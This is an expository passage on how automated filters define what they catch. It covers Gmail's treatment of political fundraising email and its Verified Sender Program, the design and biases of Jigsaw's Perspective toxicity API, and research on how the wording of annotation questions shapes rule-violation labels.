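The dispute returned in 2025 over links to fundraising sites. Republican campaigns raise money through WinRed, and Democratic ones use ActBlue. Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, told Google on June 30 that emails with WinRed links were going to spam. The firm had sent emails that differed only in the donation link. The conservative site Townhall reported that the version with the WinRed link went to spam with a warning attached, while the one with the ActBlue link reached the inbox.

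Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to Google's chief executive on August 28 that partisan treatment of comparable messages might be an unfair or deceptive practice. A Google spokesman denied any political bias. In a statement quoted by Townhall (2026), he said the filters use signals such as users' spam reports and "apply equally to all senders".

Targeted Victory's test is good evidence for the Republican side because the text was the same, so wording cannot explain the difference. Even a campaign with a clean mailing list would lose its place in the inbox for using the same donation site as the rest of its party. On September 15, Google stopped using a popular blocklist that had been flagging emails improperly, according to the New York Post.

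Another possible explanation is that WinRed emails hit spam traps more often than ActBlue emails. Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that monitors traps, found that they did so nearly four times as often in the last week of July 2025. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who runs the blocklist SURBL, told Krebs on Security that his data showed the same pattern and that the politics of a message made no difference: "It's the mechanics, they should not end up in spamtraps". If this is right, Targeted Victory would have got the same result from a filter with no information about politics, because swapping the link also swapped one domain's reputation for another's.

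The trap figures are limited too, because they count hits, which depend on how much mail each side sent. If campaigns that used WinRed sent four times as much email to equally clean lists, they would hit four times as many traps. Koli-Lõks also says that many of its traps are on old domains that people once used. Some hits may therefore come from out-of-date lists, though Dijkxhoorn thinks the senders most likely bought their lists. Both practices are careless, but they don't show how many actual recipients wanted the mail.

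Some critics object to the filtering while accepting that the filters may have worked as intended. *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the trap evidence does not address how much unaccountable power a few companies have over political communication. This is a serious point, because a campaign cannot see the model that filters its mail and, after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, has little prospect of challenging it in court. But a recipient who never signed up has no say over the campaign's list and depends on the filter for protection.

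### The estimate of lost donations

In a study published in July 2026, Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, researchers at the universities of Iowa and Alabama, estimated that spam filters cost Republicans 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million in all. Barrabi (2026) reported the results in the New York Post article *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*. The study looked at two periods in 2025. First-time WinRed donations from Outlook users fell 83% below normal from February through April, and first-time donations across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo fell 75% below normal from June 30 to September 15.

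Those figures come to about $823 per missing donation. That seems high for a first gift in response to an email, so the total probably depends a lot on how the researchers valued a new donor. The count of missing donations also depends on the baseline they chose, since political giving varies with deadlines and the news. Even so, drops of 75% and 83% are hard to dismiss. In the second period, donations fell at three rival companies at once, which a shared blocklist would explain better than a political decision at Google.

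Somebody who would have donated presumably wanted the email, so the missing donations are evidence of false positives by Google's definition. Judging whether the filters were too strict overall would also require knowing how many unwanted emails they held back and how much those emails would have bothered people. The benefit of filtering is spread over millions of inboxes, and nobody adds it up the way a party counts its lost donations.

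### The Gmail Verified Sender Program

On August 17, 2026, Google announced a program for political email that would start on September 8, eight weeks before the midterm elections. *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, described the program as a way for campaigns to "more easily bypass" the spam filter, and other headlines were similar.

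Google's own documentation is less definite. In a passage quoted in *Verified, not invited*, an analysis by Mailgun, a company that sends email for businesses, Google promises to help verified committees "reliably deliver policy-compliant and non-abusive messages". The documentation does not specify what happens to a verified message that the ordinary filter would have caught. But under the rules on penalties, a suspended committee's mail returns to standard spam filtering, so mail from committees in good standing must get some different treatment.

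The documents for the 2022 pilot described an exemption from ordinary spam detection, but the new ones do not. CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* (2026) also finds no promise of inbox placement. In *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, Cocito (2026) tells clients of NGP VAN, which supplies software to Democratic campaigns, that the program "isn't an allowlist" and does not bypass the filters at all. Google's wording does not support so strong a claim. The safest reading is that verified mail gets some advantage whose size Google has not disclosed.

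Candidates, parties and political action committees can join Google's program if they have registered with the FEC or with a state, local or tribal election authority. A nonprofit called Campaign Verify checks their identity and domain, and their emails must include technical proof of coming from that domain. Google can suspend a committee for seven days or remove it permanently if it breaks the rules. None of these checks establishes that recipients signed up. The CAN-SPAM Act, a US law on commercial email, generally does not apply to noncommercial political messages.

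Strategists in both parties expected the program to matter. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic fundraiser, called it a "VIP lane" and thought Google had given in to a false story about bias. Josh Nelson, who runs a progressive advertising platform, told the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections (*Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*) that campaigns should follow the same rule as other bulk senders and email only people who signed up. Eric Wilson, of the Republican-aligned Center for Campaign Innovation, welcomed the change and said that Democrats' better email systems had given them an advantage unrelated to their message or candidates.

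Amanda Elliott, a Republican strategist, saw the program as a test of whether Republican emails go to spam because of their politics or because of poor sending practices. It could be such a test if Google published how often recipients report emails from each party's verified committees as spam.

### How many reports reach the limit

To stay in the program and keep its advantages, a committee must keep its spam rate, the share of its emails that users report as spam, below 0.3% on average over 14 days. Since February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have applied the same 0.3% threshold to everyone who writes to personal Gmail accounts, and Google advises bulk senders to stay below 0.1%.

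A committee that sends 100,000 messages a day sends 1.4 million in 14 days. To stay below 0.3%, it must receive fewer than 4,200 reports in that time. The true limit may be lower because, as CaptainDNS explains, Google counts only authenticated messages that reached the inboxes of engaged users. If 60,000 of the daily 100,000 meet that description, the limit is 2,520 reports.

This way of counting also misses some unwanted mail. People rarely report email that is already in their spam folder, so a sender whose mail Gmail mostly filters can have a low spam rate. A bank has a similar problem, because it learns whether applicants will repay only if it lends to them.

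The way report rates are averaged can also matter, because campaigns often send in bursts. If a committee sends 10,000 emails a day for 13 days, with a report rate of 0.1%, and then 500,000 on the last day before a fundraising deadline, with a rate of 1%, the average of the 14 daily rates is about 0.16%, which is within the limit. But users have reported 5,130 of 630,000 emails, or 0.81%. If Google averages daily rates, a committee can stay within the limit even when many people report one large mailing.

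People can also abuse spam reports. If 300 opponents of a candidate sign up for a daily email and report each one as spam, they produce 4,200 reports in 14 days, enough to put the committee in the example over the limit unless Google discounts them. Under a definition based on consent, their reports would not count because all 300 asked for the mail.

Even honest spam reports depend on both how many recipients dislike an email and how readily they report it. Suppose two campaigns each send emails that 10% of their recipients do not want. If one in 50 of those people reports the first campaign's email and one in 25 reports the second's, the spam rates are 0.2% and 0.4%. The first campaign stays in the program and the second has to leave, although their emails are equally unwanted. This would be target variable bias, and it would look like political bias if the two audiences belonged to different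 parties. Google could check for it by asking a random sample of each campaign's recipients whether they want the mail, much as the 2022 pilot asked everyone.

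## Toxic comments: the Perspective API

Unlike Gmail's spam filter, comment filters often learn from people a company pays to rate messages meant for others. The best-known filter of this kind is the Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A website sends text to the API and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The website can also request scores for narrower attributes, such as insults, threats and profanity.

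Jigsaw launched the Perspective API in February 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers such as The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. It will stop working after December 31, 2026. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw explains that AI has improved and that fewer people now need a separate tool to detect toxic comments.

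The project grew out of a meeting between its developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign, according to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021). The developers concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations, and cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed. On this view, removing some comments allows more people to speak.

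### What Jigsaw asked annotators

That origin shaped the definition. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw paid crowd workers to read comments and guess whether they would make someone leave, but nobody recorded whether anyone did.

The instructions to those workers differed from the public definition that Jigsaw gave its customers. They described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful and unreasonable, or "otherwise somewhat likely" to drive a user out of the conversation or discourage them from sharing their view. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure, while an annotator could apply the label for either one. If two old friends trade insults on a football forum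 and neither is likely to leave, their comments are toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition.

The public wording also changed. An earlier version of the Perspective API site defined toxicity by whether a comment would make "you" leave a discussion, while later versions refer to "someone". This changes the question from a person's own reaction to a prediction about other people, so a thick-skinned annotator could answer no under the earlier wording and yes under the later one.

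Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxicity makes people leave. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. But some people can spend longer reading a hostile exchange while those it targets stop posting. In a Wikimedia Foundation survey, 54% of people who had experienced harassment on a project said they took part in it less afterward. Whether a comment drives people away seems to depend on who is reading, and a score computed from the text alone cannot reflect that.

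Jigsaw also got labels from the New York Times, which shared 16 million comments that its moderators had handled since 2007, with tags giving the reasons for some of the rejections. One of the resulting models estimates how likely a Times moderator would be to reject a comment. Its target includes dull and incoherent comments as well as abusive ones, and other news sites that used the model applied the Times's standards to their own comments. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the Times, told Rieder and Skop that moderators had rejected most comments under a single tag, "inflammatory". The Times would have used finer tags if anyone had known that they would become training data.

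### From ten votes to one score

For the main toxicity model, at least ten annotators read each comment without the conversation around it. They chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". The developers then had to combine the answers into one label for each comment.

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, compared two ways to turn annotators' judgments into labels for a related target, personal attacks on Wikipedia. They collected at least ten judgments on each of 115,737 comments. Agreement between annotators was moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If seven of ten annotators saw an attack, the comment's label was 1 in one set, for the majority's answer, and 0.7 in the other, for the share who saw an attack.

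Models trained on the share of people who objected to a comment did better than models trained on majority labels in all four comparisons, even at predicting what the majority thought. The best of them reached an AU-ROC of 0.966, against 0.959 for the same design trained on majority labels. A likely reason is that a majority label is the same whether six out of ten people object to a comment or all ten do, so the model has less to learn from.

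A model trained on majority labels estimates the probability that most annotators would object to a comment, while a model trained on shares estimates the fraction who would. Jigsaw adopted shares. According to a passage from its documentation that a developer quoted on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would see the comment as toxic. The score does not measure how bad a comment is, so a mild insult that everyone recognizes can score higher than a veiled threat that half of the readers miss.

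Hartmann and colleagues dispute even the "8 out of 10" reading, because Jigsaw normalized the scores on a data set in which half of the comments were toxic. Suppose 80% of the comments that score 0.8 in that set are toxic, which is odds of 4 to 1. On a forum where only 8% of comments are toxic, the odds for the same score fall to 4 × 0.08/0.92, or about 0.35 to 1, so only about 26% of the comments with that score would be toxic. A forum has to label a sample of its own users' comments to find out what 0.8 means for them.

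### One comment, three labels

Suppose ten annotators rate a comment about a particular group. The three who belong to the group all call the comment toxic, and one of the other seven agrees. The table shows what happens if a model reproduces the label exactly and a forum deletes every comment that scores above its threshold.

| How the votes combine | Label | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.7 | Rule the forum enforces |
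|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0 | Keep | Keep | Delete what more than half of annotators object to |
| Any vote counts | 1 | Delete | Delete | Delete what at least one annotator objects to |
| Share of votes | 0.4 | Delete | Keep | Delete what more than 30% (or 70%) object to |

The share lets the forum choose how much objection it takes to remove a comment, whereas the first two labels fix that amount before anyone sets a threshold.

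The share depends on who is in the pool. If the group makes up a fraction g of annotators, and people vote as they did here, the expected share is g + (1 − g)/7. With three group members in ten, that is 0.4. With one in ten, it drops to about 0.23, and the comment survives even the lower threshold. The expected share exceeds 0.7 only if the group makes up more than 65% of the annotators. A small minority therefore can't push a comment past a high threshold on its own, even if all its members object.

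Labeling a comment toxic if any annotator objects protects small groups better, but it makes the label depend on how many people Jigsaw asks. If 5% of people object to a comment, the chance that at least one annotator objects is 40% with ten annotators (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and over 99% with a hundred. This would matter in practice because, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), more than 100 annotators saw some of the comments in Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, which came from a commenting platform that closed in 2017.

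### Identity terms: errors against the label

Soon after the launch, users found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" got high toxicity scores. In 2018, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw published a study of the problem, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They inserted 51 identity terms into template sentences that were either plainly toxic or plainly harmless. A good model should give a sentence about the same score whichever term is used.

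The cause was an imbalance in the training data. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that in Dixon's data, annotators labeled 57.4% of comments containing the word "gay" as toxic. Many of those labels may have been right, since people often use the word as an insult. But a model that based its score only on that word would give every comment containing it a score of 0.574, including "I am a gay man".

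Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the terms, taken from Wikipedia articles, until text with each term was toxic about as often as the data as a whole. For example, if 574 of 1,000 comments with a word are toxic and the overall rate is 10%, the developers need to add 4,740 harmless examples with that word to bring its rate down to 10%.

Four of the same researchers and a colleague tested the result in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They compared the first public version of the toxicity model with the sixth on 77,000 template sentences, measuring how often a harmless sentence with an identity term scored lower than a toxic sentence without that term. Random scores would give a rate of 0.5.

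| Term | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |

On 1.8 million real comments, the gains were mostly limited to short comments, where the developers had added most of the new text. Short comments that mentioned Black or Asian people did not improve, because the developers had added no harmless examples for those groups.

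*Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports less favorable results. Researchers repeated a set of test sentences from August 2017, when "I am a woman" had scored twice as high as "I am a man", and got very similar results three years later. This is compatible with Borkan and colleagues' findings. Their table measures the order of the scores, and they also found that harmless sentences with many of these terms still scored higher than other harmless sentences. The higher scores may not matter at a threshold of 0.9, but a forum with a low threshold would still flag these harmless sentences.

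Jigsaw's remedy also involved a choice of values. In the Civil Comments data, 28% of the comments that mentioned homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A calibrated model that recognized little beyond the topic would correctly give those comments higher scores. Jigsaw instead follows what it calls topic neutrality, the principle that people can discuss controversial subjects in good faith and that their comments should not get higher toxicity scores because of the subject.

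### Dialect: when the labels differ

The identity-term problem was mostly a failure to predict the label, which came from annotators' votes. Ten annotators would presumably have called "I am a gay man" harmless, so a model that predicted their votes perfectly would not have flagged it. For comments in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, the problem was in the votes themselves.

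In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined several widely used sets of tweets that annotators had labeled for hate or offensiveness. Tweets with features of African American English were more likely to be labeled toxic. Classifiers trained on these sets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or if its author identified as African American.

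To check whether this gap arose because the tweets really were more offensive, Sap and colleagues drew annotators' attention to a tweet's dialect or to the likely race of its author. Annotators with this information were significantly less likely to call tweets in the dialect offensive. The tweets' wording had not changed, so at least part of the gap came from what annotators knew. The experiment cannot establish which set of labels is correct, since people who know an author's race might become too lenient, but it shows that a developer can change the target variable by adding a line to the annotators' instructions.

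Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets. Even a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged tweets in a style associated with Black users as sexist at nearly twice the rate of other tweets.

More labels from the same annotators would not close the dialect gap, but most of these experiments used public research data. Perspective also gives high toxicity scores to African American English, but Jigsaw did not publish who its annotators were. Hartmann and colleagues explain that outsiders can measure the gap but cannot tell whether it comes from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments.

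Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97, and flagged slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. Perspective also tends to miss hateful comments that contain no rude words.

### Whose votes count

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues at Jigsaw and Google tested directly whether annotators' identities affect the labels they assign. They recruited three pools of American annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments, two-thirds of which mentioned one of the two groups.

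On average, the pools hardly differed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's, and the difference from the African American pool was not statistically significant. But the averages hid disagreements in both directions. On about 12% of comments, each specialized pool's mean rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale.

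Two random groups of five people would sometimes differ that much by chance, so the 12% figure does not measure the effect of identity. The subjects of the comments are better evidence. Among comments with large disagreements, 71% mentioned one of the groups, compared with about half of those with no disagreement.

In one example, a commenter wrote sarcastically that an attacker was "not brown enough" for people to call him a terrorist. Every control annotator called this toxic, and none of the African American annotators did. Another commenter remarked that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and his victims white. All the African American annotators called this toxic, and none of the control annotators did. A label that pools everyone's votes would give the two comments about the same value, even though a different group found each one toxic.

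*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* also trained a model on each pool's ratings and compared these models with Perspective. The ranking depended on the test. On Civil Comments, whose labels come from ordinary crowd workers, Perspective had the highest AU-ROC at 0.974 and the LGBTQ pool's model the lowest at 0.869. On HateCheck, a set of hate speech test cases, the LGBTQ pool's model came first with 0.792 and Perspective last with 0.664. Hate speech is a narrower category than toxicity, so the annotators' identities may not explain all of the reversal. Still, a team that tested only on Civil Comments would have ranked the models in the wrong order for detecting hate speech.

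In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about random comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a comment toxic. Forums with different users would therefore need different labels, even if they used the same definition of toxicity.

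### How the score became a research instrument

Jigsaw intended Perspective for moderators and commenters. The project page of Conversation AI, the research effort behind it, advises against using Perspective for automated moderation because the models make too many errors. Researchers nevertheless began using it to measure toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it.

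| Use in the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| Grading the output of language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering text before training a language model | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

The first author sorted the papers by hand and used a language model as a check. The two sets of labels matched on the type of use in about 80% of cases, so the categories are approximate.

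Some of these papers used the toxicity score to measure something other than toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which no threshold brought the score close to human judgments of political incivility. The best F1, an average of precision and recall, was 0.33 out of 1.

Perspective also scores comments without their context, so "You're dead" gets the same score whether it is a joke between two people playing a video game or a threat from a former partner. It read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation did not mention. Studies of how much context matters have had mixed results. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that annotators called more comments toxic when they could see the context. Jigsaw lists a study in which the lack of context reversed a significant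 number of annotations, but giving classifiers the context did not make them more accurate.

Jigsaw retrained the models from time to time, often without telling users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings used to test whether language models produce toxic text. About 22,000 of the openings counted as toxic when the set came out in 2020. By February 2023, that number had fallen by 49% and the average toxicity score by 34%.

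The new model may have been more accurate, and a filter needs to learn new slurs. But a researcher who compared one language model's score from 2023 with another's from 2020 could mistake the change in Perspective for an improvement in language models. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. Retraining changes the rule a forum enforces even if the threshold stays the same.

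Companies also used the score to develop language models. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Suppose Perspective wrongly flags 20% of the harmless text in one dialect and 5% in another. A company that filters its training text with the score removes harmless text in the first dialect at four times the rate, so its language model learns to write that dialect less well. If the company then evaluates the model with the same score, the model is rated higher for avoiding that dialect, and the test does not show that anything is missing.

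Hartmann and colleagues call this amplification, because the second use of the score rewards the errors of the first. The logic is sound, but they did not measure the size of the effect. They acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative. They also note that Perspective attracted so much criticism partly because Jigsaw published more about it than its competitors did about their tools.

Perspective's target will remain in use after the service ends. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, learned from data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it predicts the same target. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that other researchers can check old results. They have also asked Jigsaw to release its past models and annotation guidelines. Without those, nobody will be able to score new texts the way earlier studies did.

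### Keeping the disagreement

Hartmann and colleagues want any replacement to return a score that reflects how much people agree, and to record disagreement by annotators' identity and by the group a comment targets. In the example with ten annotators, such a system would report that 100% of the group and 14% of everyone else object, instead of giving only a single score of 0.4.

Researchers have proposed several ways to build this into a model. Goyal and colleagues train a separate model for each pool of annotators. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. The forum decides what kinds of people should sit on a jury, and the system fills the seats with annotators from its data and combines their predicted ratings.

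Suppose the forum uses juries of 12 and deletes any comment that a majority would object to. If the group in the example gets four seats, about 4 + 8/7, or 5.1, jurors object and the comment stays up. With six seats, about 6.9 object and the forum deletes it. The forum's owner has to choose the number of seats and can defend that choice in public. With ordinary labels, the group's share depends on who signed up for the annotation work.

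Even with a more detailed score, somebody still has to decide whose objections prevail, because a forum can take only one action on the comment. Rieder and Skop quote a related point from Robert Gorwa and colleagues, that even a perfectly accurate classifier has to "privilege certain formalizations of offence above others".

This reply is correct about deletion, but many forums have other options. Coral, a commenting platform that uses Perspective, warns a commenter whose comment scores above the threshold and lets them edit it. If the new version still scores too high, the comment goes to a moderator before anyone else sees it. Jigsaw's browser extension Tune let each reader choose how much toxicity to see, so two readers of the same page could get different results. A personal filter suits people who find rudeness unpleasant. It does less for the target of a threat or a rumor, because everyone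 with a more tolerant setting can still read it.

The forum in the example could delete comments that score above 0.7, publish those below 0.3, and send the rest to a moderator along with each group's votes. The disputed comment scored 0.4, so a moderator would review it and see that all three members of the group had objected. The moderator would still need a rule for how much weight to give their objection.

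## Rule violations: what annotators are asked, and classifiers that read a written policy

Jigsaw's annotators gave their own impression of whether a comment was toxic. A platform that enforces written rules instead needs a label that records whether a comment breaks a particular rule. It can ask annotators, but their answers depend on how much of the rule they see and on whether the question mentions the rule at all. Developers can also give a language model the text of the rule and have the model apply it to each comment.

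### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways to collect labels. In descriptive labeling, annotators give their own view, and researchers treat disagreements as information about what people believe. In prescriptive labeling, annotators apply a single view set out in the guidelines, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. A researcher who studies what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that most data set creators had chosen neither approach, so their labels captured neither the range of opinion nor any one rule.

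They tested the difference on 200 tweets. Sixty annotators, split at random into three groups of 20, labeled every tweet as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

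In the last column, 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators with a short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave personal opinions, and they disagreed about mostly the same tweets. A developer who shows annotators one sentence about hate speech is therefore probably still collecting opinions, even if the question mentions criteria.

Detailed guidelines are expensive because someone who knows the subject well has to write them, and annotators need training and time to look things up. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Even detailed guidelines leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment.

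### The facts-and-norms experiment

The question annotators are asked matters as well as the guidelines. Suppose a school bans short skirts and wants a program to check photos of outfits. Its developers could ask annotators whether each outfit includes a short skirt, then have the program apply the ban. This looks efficient because the same factual labels could serve schools with different dress codes. Logically, it should give the same result as asking annotators whether each outfit breaks the rule.

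Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that it does not. They invented four rules, each banning three features, and collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule.

| Data set | An item breaks the rule if it has any of these features | Extra violations when people were asked only about features |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
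| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

The researchers recruited 3,373 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One group said whether each of the three features was present and never saw the rule. If a person said yes to any feature, the computer recorded that person's label for the item as a violation. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified the answer. Each item received labels from twenty people in each group.

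Balagopalan and colleagues call the first group's labels descriptive and the second group's normative. "Factual labels" and "judgment labels" are clearer here, because Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" for personal opinions. Balagopalan and colleagues count both of Röttger's methods as factual, since neither involves asking annotators directly whether a post violates a policy. This distinction is fine, because asking whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech is close to asking whether it breaks a rule against hate speech.

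In all four data sets, people who judged whether the rule was broken found fewer violations than people who were asked about features. Suppose 60% of the people asked about features say that a dog has at least one banned trait. With a typical gap, only 40% to 45% of the people who read the rule would say that the dog broke it. If the building goes by majority vote, it would ban the dog under the factual labels but not under the judgment labels.

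The share of items on which the two groups differed significantly ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. It was 63% for meals on which the people asked about features often disagreed with one another.

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against held-out judgment labels. In every data set, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly predicted violations more often. Using factual labels lowered accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% random noise to the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. On comments, switching to a larger language model raised accuracy by about 2%, while switching to judgment labels raised it by about 5.5%.

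### Possible reasons for the gap

Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the gap. People who judged whether items broke the rule knew what the labels were for, so the researchers told a third group the setting, such as an office or school, but not the rule. The gap remained. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke the rule, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the violation.

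The researchers' preferred explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could hurt somebody. A mistaken ruling punishes someone who did nothing wrong, while a mistaken description is only inaccurate. Somebody who thinks a wrongful accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation should be at least 67% sure before reporting one, instead of 50%. This explanation is plausible, but the gap was larger for school meals than for people's clothes, even though a wrong ruling about clothes seems more personal. Balagopalan said the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens", in an article that Neuroscience News reprinted as *AI Models Misjudge Rule Violations*.

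The way the computer combined the answers may also have widened the gap. For 11 of the 12 features, people were less likely to report the feature when they were judging the rule. Suppose 20% of people see each of three features when asked about facts, and 15% do when asked about the rule. If the answers are independent, the share who see at least one feature is 49% when asked about facts (1 − 0.8³) and 39% when asked about the rule (1 − 0.85³), so a 5-point difference on each feature becomes a 10-point difference on the violation.

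Balagopalan and colleagues treated judgment labels as correct because they wanted to automate the judgments people make, so their experiment does not establish that the lenient answers were right. If they had scored the models against factual labels, the ranking would presumably have been reversed. A landlord who wants every large dog out of the building might prefer the stricter labels, and a school might worry that annotators excuse some students more readily than others. The researchers reply that factual labels can be biased too, and they would rather collect judgments under conditions designed to limit bias.

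The size of the gap in real systems is also unknown. The rules were invented, and the participants all came from one website and lived in the United States or Canada. The researchers also picked items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, so ordinary data would contain fewer borderline cases. They list the Perspective API among the systems that use factual labels to enforce rules, but they found no public example of rulings based on factual labels alone because companies disclose so little about their labeling.

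### When a rule depends on intent

Many rules about online abuse depend on what the author meant, which an annotator can't see the way they can see whether a dog is large. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) quotes several such rules. Twitter's policy covered groups that had "systematically and intentionally" promoted hateful conduct. Instagram may allow hate speech that a user shares to challenge it or raise awareness, and asks such users to make their intent clear. TikTok's definition covers content that "intends to or does attack" a group, so a post can break that rule whatever its author meant.

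Wang and colleagues reviewed 42 data sets used to train abuse detectors. The annotation guidelines mentioned intent in 20 of them. In 15, annotators saw some context, such as the rest of the conversation, and in 14 they had to identify the target of the abuse. Only three data sets had all of these. The researchers also reviewed 168 papers on detection algorithms. Of these, 16 used data about the user, the most common kind of contextual information, and two used the platform's rules.

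The damage depends on whether the annotators or the classifier lacks the information. Suppose 100 people post the same sentence containing a slur, 70 of them to attack somebody and 30 to report what a stranger shouted at them. The rule bans only the attacks. If annotators read the surrounding conversation but the classifier gets only the sentence, the labels are right and the classifier's best score for every copy is 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, it deletes all 100. Its accuracy on these posts is 70%, so the developers can see that something is wrong.

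If annotators also see only the sentence, they may label all 100 posts as attacks. The classifier then deletes them all and scores 100% on the test. The target has become "looks like an attack to a reader without context", and the test shows no errors even though the 30 people who reported abuse lose their posts.

Wang and colleagues recommend giving annotators more context, though they warn that this raises privacy concerns and may lower agreement, because people interpret context differently. They also suggest that platforms ask users about their purpose before they post. An abusive user can lie, but the question may make others reconsider. A platform could instead drop intent from its rules and ban certain words, which would be easier to enforce but would silence people who quote abuse to report it.

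The review covered academic work up to early 2024, and large platforms may use more information internally than researchers can get.

### From fixed categories to policies supplied as text

OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier learned fixed rules from labeled examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some had finer grades. Under hateful content, for instance, annotators separated calls for violence from derogatory stereotypes, and both from acceptable cases such as quoting a hateful remark to comment on it. The labeling was prescriptive, and the researchers met annotators regularly to discuss disputed cases, then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions.

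The classifier learned from the resulting labels and never received the instructions, so a customer who disagreed with a definition could not change it by editing a document. For example, "I will kill you" counted as violence, though Markov and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unobjectionable in fiction. Changing such a rule meant relabeling examples and retraining the model, and the examples were hard to find. Only 0.04% of the sampled prompts involved self-harm.

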